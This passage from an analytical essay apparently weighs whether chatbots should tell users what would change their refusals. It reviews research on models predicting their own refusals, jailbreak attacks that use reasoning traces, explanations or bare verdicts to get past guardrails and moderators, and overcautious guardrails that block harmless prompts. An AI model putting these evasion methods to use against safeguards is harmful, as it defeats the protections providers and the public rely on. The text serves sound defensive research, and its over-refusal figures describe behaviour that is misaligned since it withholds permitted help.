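| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

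Accuracy mixes up two things, how well a model can tell its refusals from its answers and how readily it predicts a refusal. To separate them, Gondil used a measure from signal detection theory called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of its refusals that the model predicted, and F is the share of the requests it answered that it had predicted it would refuse. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a model predicts 84% of its refusals and wrongly predicts a refusal for 16% of the requests it answers, its d′ is about 2. A model that guesses at random has equal H and F, so its d′ is 0 however often it guesses "refuse".

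Across all requests, d′ was high, ranging from 2.4 for GPT-5.2 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's d′ of 3.29 was slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, although Llama's predictions were wrong far more often. Llama could distinguish requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal too readily. Even on requests it almost always answered, only 69% of its predictions were right. On requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1.

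The inconsistent requests are the most relevant here because changing only the wording changed the decision. A model that knows what would change its refusals should be able to predict which wordings it will refuse.

Accuracy of 56% to 79% on these requests is worse than it looks, because someone who knew only the more common verdict for each request could get about 67% by always predicting it. With three wordings, an inconsistent model normally gives one verdict twice and the other once. The Claude models beat the 67% baseline by roughly 8 to 12 points, GPT-5.2 about matched it, and Llama matched it or did worse. The samples are also small, ranging from 18 inconsistent requests for Llama to 75 for GPT-5.2.

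Some of the inconsistency may be chance, which no model could predict. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six models the requests each had refused, except clearly harmful ones, four more times, unchanged. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of these requests got both refusals and answers. Under the loosest scoring rule, the range was 22% to 34%. So when a model's suggestion works, sending the original request again might sometimes have worked too.

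Of Claude Sonnet 4's 63 wrong predictions, 60 were refusals that never came. A model that overpredicts its refusals will probably suggest bigger changes than necessary, which would fit with the overshooting in the tables. GPT-5.2's errors went both ways, and it made 80% of them at the highest level of confidence, so its stated confidence would not have helped much in spotting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was more informative. It gave the top rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98% of those were right.

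Judging a finished request is presumably easier than writing one that will get through. Jordan has some evidence on writing requests, though the goal was to have them refused. Claude Opus 5 was asked to write questions that it would itself refuse, and only 9 of its 40 were usable. GPT-5.6 sol worked from real examples of questions Opus 5 had refused and questions it had answered, and 28 of its 40 were usable. Jordan concludes that models are "poor witnesses to their own refusals". But when GPT-5.6 sol had to produce a more varied set from examples, its success rate fell to 23%, about the same as Opus 5's. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how varied the questions were rather than how well each model understood Opus 5.

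Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026, *Introspective Coupling*) came closest to asking a model what would change its refusal. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a request and a sentence describing the user's role. They asked whether its response would change without that sentence, and if so, to what. The researchers chose what to remove, so the model only had to predict the effect.

Without special training, the model was right only 14% to 18% of the time on this task and two others. Random guessing would have done better on refusals, which have only about four possible answers. The model may have misunderstood the format of the question as well as its own behavior. It did far better after the researchers trained it on thousands of examples of how its responses had changed. When they also trained it on other material that altered its refusals, its explanations shifted to match the new behavior,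 even though they gave it no new explanations to learn from. But the model never learned to predict when removing the role would turn an answer into a refusal, because this happened so rarely.

So an untrained model's poor self-knowledge may not be permanent. Guo and colleagues want models to explain themselves accurately so that people can oversee them. If developers adopt this kind of training, premise 2 will become more plausible, and models' answers will become more useful to both honest users and attackers.

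### Whether an outsider could know the same things

Withholding a chatbot's answer about what would change its refusal is only worthwhile if the answer draws on something that outsiders lack. If another model can predict the chatbot's refusals just as well as the chatbot can, an attacker can ask that model instead.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing your own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel in yourself but can only infer in other people from what they say and how they look. A correct self-report is not enough to show that a model has such access. In one experiment the paper describes, a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, but another model could work out the temperature equally well from the same text.

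The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment by Binder and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information that wasn't in the records.

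*Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes an objection that the advantage is often limited to simple settings and does not consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that Binder and colleagues had to train their model to predict its own behavior, and that it could be simulating its response and reporting the result. They do not count this as introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states. The distinction does not matter to an attacker, because a model that could accurately simulate its response to an edited request would give valid counterfactuals whether or not it was introspecting.

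Singh and colleagues' own experiments are more of a problem for premise 2. They re-examined studies in which models had seemed to report on their internal activity, and showed that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models' success had not required any knowledge of that activity.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the other side. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. A model decided the first case in a pair and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on the second case, once with the explanation and once without.

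The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. To compare models fairly, the researchers divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. The 18 models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by another model that had made the same decision, even a stronger model. This suggests that at least some of the information came from inside the model.

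Between 5% and 15% of these explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to get the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve it into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who took the explanation at face value would not have predicted that the swap would change the decision.

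The study used ordinary explanations of ordinary decisions, so it doesn't show that models can name an edit that would flip a refusal, but it does make it hard to argue that their self-explanations are worthless. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behavior, but that good performance on one task doesn't automatically carry over to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed.

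Finding a large edit that gets a request answered doesn't require inside knowledge of the model. Jordan also took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions, and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. An outsider could make the same change to almost any request, but someone who wanted the instructions would still not have them. A model's own answer about what would change its refusal could help an attacker only when the edit has to be smaller than this.

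### The threshold example with a realistic error

In the earlier example, a system refuses any request with a risk score above 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the threshold and starts with a refused request at 0.8, so an exact minimal counterfactual would reveal the threshold.

Suppose instead that the counterfactual overshoots by 0.16, as o3's did on average on the income task. It names a score of 0.34. The attacker tries 0.34 and gets an answer, so the threshold must be between 0.34 and 0.8, a range of 0.46. Without the counterfactual, the attacker's first query would have been at 0.4, halfway between 0 and 0.8, and would have left a range of 0.40. The counterfactual is therefore worth about one more attempt, and strictly speaking slightly less:

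$$\log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.46} \approx 0.8 \text{ queries}$$

DeepSeek-R1 70B had the smallest average overshoot on the income task, at 0.06. An answer that accurate would be worth about 1.2 queries. At o3's overshoot of 0.42 on house prices, the value falls to about 0.15 of a query. At o3's overshoot of 0.50 on heart disease, the score in the counterfactual is zero, which gives the attacker no information.

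An attacker could ask for the smallest change instead, but the suggested change would probably be too small. If the answer is 0.7 and the system refuses that too, the range shrinks only from 0.8 to 0.7, which saves about 0.2 of a query. A small edit is more likely to work if the request starts just above the threshold, but then the attacker's own small edits are also more likely to work.

The 0.16 error is an average, and the size of the overshoot varied, so the attacker can't find the threshold at once by correcting for it. The figure also comes from a table of ages and education levels, and nobody has measured how far a chatbot's suggestions overshoot its boundary for refusals. The calculation shows how quickly errors reduce the value of a counterfactual, but it doesn't estimate that value for any real chatbot, whose boundary an attacker can't search for by halving.

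### Decisions the model did not make

All of this evidence is about decisions the model made itself. When a guardrail blocks a request instead, the model has no special knowledge of the reason, and better introspection would not help it find out.

 

Guardrails, rather than the models themselves, account for many refusals in some products. Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to six models. With Claude Opus 5, a guardrail blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so about half of the refusals came from the guardrail. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from collections that their makers had labelled harmless. Guardrails blocked 146 prompts sent to GPT-5.6 sol and none sent to Claude Haiku 4.5.

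A model that explains a guardrail's decision can still guess well, based on what guardrails usually look for. But any other capable model can make the same guess, and an attacker could ask one of those instead.

### Untested and tested counterfactuals

A model's own counterfactual is a prediction, unlike one found by a search program, which has already been tested. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two kinds at deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. None of its three models had used a formal procedure to find their counterfactuals. Claude openly described a rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods that nobody could verify, and Llama gave inconsistent accounts and sometimes changed both records at once.

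An attacker can turn the first kind into the second by sending the suggested request in a new conversation. If one in twenty of the attacker's own rewordings works and one in five of the model's suggestions does, asking the model cuts the average number of attempts needed from twenty to five. Premise 2 can therefore hold even if models are unreliable, as long as their suggestions succeed more often than the attacker's own guesses and keep the harmful aim.

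The calculation assumes that each suggestion has an independent chance of working. Llama's failed edits on the income task consistently failed again when repeated, so retrying a failed suggestion is unlikely to help, and the attacker needs different ones to try.

Most of these experiments tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its refusals slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear link between commercial models' size and the quality of their explanations, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

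A direct test would take requests that a current model has refused, ask the model for an edit to each that would get an answer, and send each edited request several times in fresh conversations. Researchers would need to resend the original requests unchanged, to measure how often the model answers them by chance, and to try edits from a different model, to see whether the refusing model's own edits work better. They would also have to check whether each new answer still served the purpose of the original request.

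## What jailbreak experiments show about explaining refusals

Premise 3 of the case for withholding is that attackers succeed more often with a counterfactual explanation than without one. This might be false even if the explanation is accurate. Jailbreak experiments seem a natural place to look for evidence, because in a typical one an attacking program sends a request, looks at the response and tries again. But their designers usually wanted to show that an attack works, and few varied what the attacker saw after a refusal.

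After a refusal, an attacker may see only the refusal, a stated reason as well, or even the model's reasoning trace, which may include concerns that the reply leaves out. From a reason or a trace, the attacker might be able to guess what would change the refusal.

### Hiding the reasoning trace

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison close to the one needed for premise 3. An automated attacker received the target's replies either with or without the reasoning traces. Hiding the traces lowered the attacker's success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. The table gives the results for two models on three standard collections of harmful requests.

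| Requests | Target | Success with trace | Success without trace | Average queries with trace | Average queries without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| AdvBench (50) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| StrongREJECT (54) | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| StrongREJECT (54) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
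| HarmBench (50) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| HarmBench (50) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Each drop in success is only one, two or three requests. Across all six rows, the attacker succeeded 297 times out of 308 with the trace and 285 times without it. Success fell in every row, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the rows share targets and requests, so they aren't six independent tests.

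The small drop may understate how much the trace helped the attacker. Most attacks succeeded on the first attempt, before there was any refusal to learn from. On HarmBench, for example, 31 of the 50 attacks on o4-mini did. The trace could affect only the other 19, and hiding it prevented two of those, or about one in ten. The trace would have more chances to help against a model that refuses nearly every first attempt. The query averages may also understate its effect, because they exclude failed attacks, in which the attacker ran out of attempts.

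Liang and colleagues also let the attacker see the target's written reply, including any reason it gave for refusing, whether or not the attacker saw the trace. The experiment therefore measures what the trace adds to the reply. It can't show how much giving a reason helps an attacker compared with refusing without one.

### Explanations the target did not give

An attacker can get explanations of its failures from a model other than the one that refused. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that an attacker succeeded on 48.3% of tasks when it received an explanation of each failed attempt, against 36.1% when it kept no record of those failures. This 12-point gain is much larger than the effect of the trace. The explanations came from a separate model that the attacker used to score the target's replies, so the attacker would have done just as well if the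 target had refused to explain anything.

Part of the gain might also have come from the attacker remembering that an attempt had failed, rather than from the explanation itself, because without explanations it lost all memory of failed attempts. The overall rate is imprecise because it is the plain average of two benchmarks, one of them small. The published percentages fit 15 tasks in one and 90 in the other, so a single task in the smaller one would move the average by about 3 points.

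Still, the result changes what must be shown to support premise 3. A capable attacker can already write its own explanation of why an attempt failed, so the target's explanation helps only to the extent that it adds to the attacker's.

Models that moderate online posts are classifiers that block text, as guardrails are. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, showed an attacker both the verdicts and the written reasons of seven leading models acting as moderators. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the share of harmful posts that got through rose from 38.4% to 80.3%.

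This 42-point rise combines the effects of rewriting the posts, trying repeatedly and reading the reasons, because the lower figure is for the original posts, submitted once and unchanged. No version of the experiment gave the attacker only the verdicts, without the reasons, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the rest.

Two further tests add a little evidence. In one, Jian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and changed the model that did the rewriting. The success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly declined to help or wrote harmless versions. All three had access to the same kind of feedback, so the benefit of an explanation depends heavily on which model uses it.

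In the other test, the researchers took posts rewritten to get past one moderator and sent them unchanged to a second, which missed 49% to 55% of them. The second moderators had missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, and about 73% after a full attack aimed at them. So roughly 40% to 50% of the gain from a full attack carried over to a moderator that had given the attacker no feedback. An attacker could practice on a model that explains itself freely and then target one that doesn't. The rest of the gain depended on feedback from the targeted moderator, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the moderator's reasons from the effect of its verdicts.

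### When asking matters more than the answer

In an older paper, *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) had GPT-4 explain its refusals as part of an attack that succeeded on 98% of requests. They never ran the attack without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed, and the result is not direct support for premise 3.

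The researchers' account suggests that the content of the explanation may not have mattered much. They call the explanation step vital because it kept the model from immediately rejecting what came next. The last stage of the attack also worked fairly well without any explanation, with success rates of 58% on GPT-4 and 32% on GPT-4 Turbo.

If asking for an explanation helped attackers mainly by keeping the model engaged, a false explanation would have worked as well as a true one. Making explanations vaguer would then do little to stop attackers. It would work better for the model to judge each new request as strictly as the first, whatever it has said in between.

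### What verdicts alone are worth

An attacker who gets only bare refusals can still do surprisingly well with many attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now very old model, repeating each one 100 times with the same wording. According to the stricter of the two judges they report for this test, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, compared with none when each request was sent only once.

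If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

Suppose an explanation doubles an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%. With one attempt, the attacker gains one percentage point. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 64%. With 500, it is above 99% either way. The explanation can therefore look useless or important depending on how many attempts the experiment allows. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, since attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others, but the general pattern should hold.

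Attackers need many more attempts to get past strong guardrails. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in 2026 an automated attack using only the guardrails' verdicts got past Anthropic's guardrails with about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's with about 800,000. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this attack evaded Anthropic's guardrail on three Claude models for 92% to 100% of test prompts.

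So a bare verdict is enough for a determined expert, and the queries are cheap, at about $330 and $210. But UK AISI ran the attack on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and it expects repeated flags to get an ordinary account banned. It also notes that verdict-only feedback blocks most earlier automated attacks, because they rely on richer feedback, such as confidence scores or written explanations.

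This is probably the best argument for premise 3. A counterfactual explanation gives an attacker verbal feedback. If that feedback let the attacker succeed with a few dozen queries instead of hundreds of thousands, the provider would lose its best chance of noticing the attack. It is unknown whether explanations would save anywhere near that many queries, and the attacks in the other studies needed far fewer because their targets were much easier.

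### What developers tell their testers

When AI companies want outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards, they tell them much more than whether a request was blocked. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), British testers could read the reasoning traces of OpenAI's safety monitors and its internal policy on biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers saw live scores from its classifiers and detailed lists of prohibited requests. (CAISI is UK AISI's American counterpart.) Both companies report that the extra information made testing faster or more efficient, and UK AISI agrees that it helped its evaluations.

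The testers are experienced and were attacking real guardrails, so their view deserves some weight. But they also had many other advantages, including versions of the models with safeguards removed and regular contact with engineers at both companies. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts. Neither company describes a comparison group without the extra information. A monitor's full reasoning or a running score also reveals far more than a chatbot's remark about what would have changed its answer.

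By contrast, testers in Anthropic's public bounty program got some feedback but had little success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they learned how the guardrails worked and which of their answers were detailed enough to count, but none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten target questions. This doesn't show that feedback is harmless, because the testers learned how well their answers had scored, not why the guardrail had blocked a request. The guardrail was also so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and better feedback may not have been enough to overcome it. A later program, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gave testers target questions and access to the guarded model, but it didn't compare different kinds of feedback either.

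### How much to trust a success rate

All these percentages depend on how answers were judged to be harmful, usually by another AI model. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 answers they read, 31 just repeated the request in English. The program had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

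The models that judge whether an attack succeeded can also decline to grade an answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defenses against jailbreaks, reports that counting those cases as failed attacks would have lowered measured success by 7 to 9 points, more than the whole effect of hiding the reasoning trace. In Liang and colleagues' data, the measured success rate of the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench ranged from 66% to 100%, depending on the judge.

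If a judge is equally lenient towards both sides of a comparison, much of the error cancels out. Less of it cancels when the two sides produce different kinds of answers, which counterfactual explanations could easily cause. They might steer attackers towards milder requests, which get cooperative answers with little harmful content. A lenient judge would count these as successes, making the explanations seem more dangerous than they are. Similarly, in Anthropic's bounty program, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading system, and many of the answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

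Automatic judges can also miss harmful messages. When people checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation in Jian and colleagues' experiment, they found that 81% still conveyed the harmful message. The automatic judge had detected it in only 62%.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared attackers who received counterfactual explanations with attackers who received only bare refusals. An experiment to compare them would need four groups, each with the same attacking model, target, requests and number of queries.

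| Group | What the attacker sees after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Only that the system refused |
| Reason | The verdict and a short statement of what the system objected to |
| True counterfactual | The verdict and an edit that flips the decision |
| False counterfactual | The verdict and a similar edit that doesn't |

The researchers would have to find and test the edits themselves beforehand, and match the true and false edits for length and for how much of the request they change.

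Comparing the first two groups would show how much a stated reason helps attackers, and comparing the reason with the true counterfactual would show how much the counterfactual adds. The false counterfactual would check for the problem with the GPT-4 study. If attackers do as well with false edits as with true ones, the accuracy of the explanation doesn't matter, and they are benefiting from the exchange itself or from having something new to try.

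A real chatbot would give a mixture of true and false counterfactuals. If a share v of its answers are valid, the overall effect on an attacker's chance of success is roughly

$$\Delta p = v \, \Delta_{\text{true}} + (1 - v) \, \Delta_{\text{false}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the changes in success, compared with a bare verdict, that true and false counterfactuals produce. To use made-up numbers, suppose a true one adds 20 percentage points, a false one costs the attacker 2 points in wasted effort, and one answer in five is valid. The overall gain is then 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2, or 2.4 points. The two effects have to come from an experiment, but researchers could measure v separately for each new model.

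In the experiment, each request for an explanation should count towards the attacker's query limit. Every attacker should be allowed to write its own diagnosis of each failure, since Novikova and colleagues' attacker could do that without the target's help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success accumulates over repeated attempts, which would also show whether explanations raise the final success rate or only help attackers reach the same rate sooner. Judges should grade each answer against the original request without knowing which group it came from.

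The target should be a current model that attackers sometimes beat and sometimes don't. It would also take many more than 50 requests. For an ordinary significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.8 \times \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

requests. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 per group. With 50 per group, the difference would have to be around 27 points. Using the same requests in all four groups should reduce these numbers somewhat.

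Researchers could run such an experiment without producing anything dangerous. They could choose target questions about weapons whose answers would not themselves be hazardous, as Anthropic did for its bounty program.

Researchers could also repeat the experiment with people in place of the attacking program. Someone with no technical skill may give up after two or three refusals with little idea why they failed, so a plain suggestion could help them more than it helps a program that can try hundreds of rewordings. This would be slow and expensive, but recruiting people is feasible, since the bounty program had an estimated 183 active testers.

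## Honest changes, gaming and secrecy in strategic classification

Premise 4 of the case for withholding is that attackers can make the change named in a counterfactual explanation and keep their harmful aim. Whether they can do so depends on the change. Schools, banks and welfare agencies face a similar problem when people find out how these institutions make decisions. Research on this problem, called strategic classification, offers a theory and some field evidence.

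### A school, its applicants and their books

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose pupils by the number of books at home. But parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of gaming.

The model is a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 to the inputs it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Then each subject, who starts with an input x, can change it to another input x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). The subject picks the x′ that gives the best result after subtracting the cost:

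$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \left[ f(x') - c(x, x') \right]$$

A subject gains 2 when the decision changes from −1 (rejected) to +1 (accepted). A rejected subject therefore changes its input only if it can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2, and it picks the one with the lowest cost. The decision-maker wants the final decisions to be correct for subjects' original inputs.

Suppose the applicants' families own between 0 and 200 books, spread evenly, and only children from homes with more than 60 books will do well. Each extra book costs 0.05, so a family will buy just under 40 at most. If the school publishes a cutoff of 60 books, every family with more than 20 will buy enough to reach it, and a fifth of all applicants get in when they shouldn't. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families with more than 60 books buy enough to reach it and the rest don't try. The school then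 makes every decision correctly, but families with between 60 and 100 books have to buy books they didn't need. Anthropic's safety margin puts a similar burden on people with harmless requests.

The higher cutoff works only because books cost money. If they were free, every family could reach any cutoff, and the school would learn nothing from the number of books.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a change costs a spammer roughly the revenue it loses. Removing a link to malware is expensive, for example, because the message then no longer serves its purpose. A classifier that allowed for these costs was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. In a harmful request, whatever would make the answer harmful is like the malware link. An attacker can't remove it and still get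 the answer they want, but they can freely change most of the other words.

### Improvement and gaming

Hardt and colleagues assume that buying books never makes a child a better pupil. But some parents might read the new books to their children. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two cases by asking what a change causes. It is an improvement if it raises the quality the classifier is trying to predict, and gaming if it raises only the prediction. If Y is the true quality, the improvement that a classifier f encourages is

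$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y \text{ after people respond to } f \,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y \,\right],$$

where E means the average over everyone. If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement on the whole. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues' main example is a company that prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source software. An applicant who contributes more is improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers just happen to contribute more. Contributions and skill are correlated in both cases, so the company can't tell improvement from gaming without knowing whether contributing increases skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind, even if the designer doesn't realize it.

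Checking whether a classifier relies on causes or symptoms also isn't enough to tell whether it encourages improvement or gaming. A coding test measures skill without creating it, but applicants will learn to program if that is easier than cheating on the test. Miller and colleagues show formally that a classifier based only on a symptom can encourage improvement when improving is easy enough compared with gaming.

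For a refusal, the quality to predict is roughly how much harm the answer would do if the person asking had it. A change is an improvement if it reduces that harm, and gaming if it flips the decision without reducing the harm.

By this definition, honest users game refusals too. Someone who rewords a harmless question to get past an overcautious filter hasn't made the question safer, because it was already safe. Miller and colleagues point out that people usually call adaptation good or bad from the system operator's point of view, and they cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way to exercise control over a decision. Premise 4 therefore concerns only the gaming of correct refusals.

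### Three kinds of change to a request

A counterfactual for a refused request can change its substance, a claim about the person asking, or only its wording.

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to write fake five-star reviews. It refuses, and says it would have written a message inviting real customers to leave reviews. This changes the substance of the request. If the owner accepts, nobody is deceived, and if the owner still wants fake reviews, the suggestion hasn't helped. A chatbot can safely suggest such a change to anyone, provided that the new answer would be harmless whoever received it. (Someone might still assemble something harmful from several harmless answers, but they could do that without an explanation.)

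Suppose someone asks for the answer key to a textbook, and the chatbot says it would have given it to a teacher. A student can then type that they are a teacher, and nobody checks. Being a teacher causes people to say they are one, not the reverse, so the student's claim brings no improvement, unlike the change in the open-source example.

In a made-up example, 50 teachers and 50 students ask for the key. Before the chatbot explains its refusals, 40 teachers mention their job and 5 students pretend to be teachers, so 89% of the people who claim to be teachers are telling the truth (40 out of 45). Once everyone knows that claiming to be a teacher works, all 50 teachers say so, but so do 40 students, and the figure falls to 56% (50 out of 90). The explanation helps ten teachers who hadn't thought to mention their job, but it makes the claim much less informative. That may be acceptable for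 a textbook, but not for a subject where one false claim could do serious damage.

The third kind of change affects only the wording. A programmer asks how to kill a process, meaning how to stop a running program, and a crude filter blocks the word "kill". Advice to write "stop" instead gets the programmer the answer they should have had in the first place. But if the system was right to refuse a request, a rewording that gets it answered exposes a flaw in the filter. So the safety of this kind of advice depends on whether the refusal was a mistake.

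If the chatbot itself refused and can detect that only the wording was at fault, it can answer the original question instead of explaining what to change. If the request is harmful, it should refuse both the original and the reworded version. Suggesting new wording is mainly useful when a guardrail that the chatbot can't overrule blocked the request.

### Dual-use requests

The three kinds are hardest to apply to dual-use requests, where the same answer helps honest and dishonest people. For example, an owner who has lost the key to a filing cabinet and a colleague who wants to snoop in it need the same instructions for opening it.

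| What changes | Possible counterfactual | Effect for the owner | Effect for the snoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Ask how to find a locksmith | Gets in, but has to pay | Has to convince a locksmith |
| Claim | Say that the cabinet is yours | Gets the instructions | Gets the instructions |
| Wording | Write "regain access to" instead of "open" | Gets the instructions | Gets the instructions |

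The harm depends on who owns the cabinet, and no change to the text can affect that. The locksmith option comes closest to telling the two people apart, because it passes the decision to someone who can ask for proof. For a filing cabinet, the chatbot should probably just answer. When the stakes are much higher, only the change of substance is safe to suggest, even though it gives honest people less than they wanted.

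Dual-use requests also make the kinds of change harder to tell apart. Removing a single word can change the substance of a request, as it did with the solvent, and so can adding a claim. If a user says that a lesson on locks is for ten-year-olds, the answer should be simpler, and it will be less useful to a burglar whether or not the class exists.

Changes can also be more or less substantive. Asking for an explanation instead of instructions, as Jordan's rewritten requests did, removes some of the danger, but a good explanation of how a lock works still helps someone open one. It therefore seems better to compare the answers than to classify the edits to the request. If the new answer would serve the harmful aim nearly as well as the one the system withheld, the change is gaming.

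### When explanations help the decision-maker

A decision-maker may benefit when people act on an explanation, though the fear of gaming can obscure this. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, describe a bank that tells a customer it would lend to her if she cut her credit card debt by 20%. She pays off the debt and saves on interest. She is then more likely to repay the loan, so the bank gains as well.

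In their model, the bank gains P − γ from accepting an applicant, where P is the chance that the applicant repays and γ is the chance at which the bank breaks even. If γ is 0.7, the bank rejects an applicant with a P of 0.5. If an explanation then leads the applicant to make changes that raise P to 0.8, the bank gains 0.1 by accepting that applicant.

This requires the change to be genuine. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that anyone who acquires a new set of features becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had them, and they acknowledge that this will often be false in practice. If the applicant in the example only appears to have changed, P stays at 0.5 and the bank loses 0.2. With a share q of genuine changes, the bank's average gain is

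$$0.1\,q - 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.3\,q - 0.2,$$

so explaining pays only if more than two-thirds of the changes are genuine.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also found that the bank does better by naming the change that improves the applicant most, out of those the applicant would be willing to make, than by giving a minimal counterfactual. In simulations on loans from LendingClub and a set of credit card records, their explanations earned the decision-maker more than minimal ones or none at all.

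The gains were largest when the researchers designed the lending policy together with the explanations. The resulting policy turned down some applicants who were already good enough, because doing so could lead them to improve further. In the credit card data, better explanations alone led few people to improve, partly because nobody can erase a history of overdue payments. The researchers also let some people see an explanation meant for someone else and follow whichever suited them better. The advantage remained even when such leaks were common.

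For a chatbot, the assumption that changes are genuine holds only for changes of substance, not for the other two kinds. A provider can therefore do as the bank does and suggest a generous change of substance instead of the smallest edit that would work. The overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found might thus make a chatbot's suggestions safer.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hardt and colleagues argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution" to people gaming a rule once they know it, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. In Germany, for instance, volunteers collected people's data to try to work out the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score.

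Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found that secrecy can also backfire on the decision-maker. They consider a firm that designs its classifier f to withstand gaming by people who know it, and then keeps it secret anyway. People form an estimate f̂ from the decisions they have seen, and respond to that instead. The price of opacity is the resulting rise in the firm's error rate:

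$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

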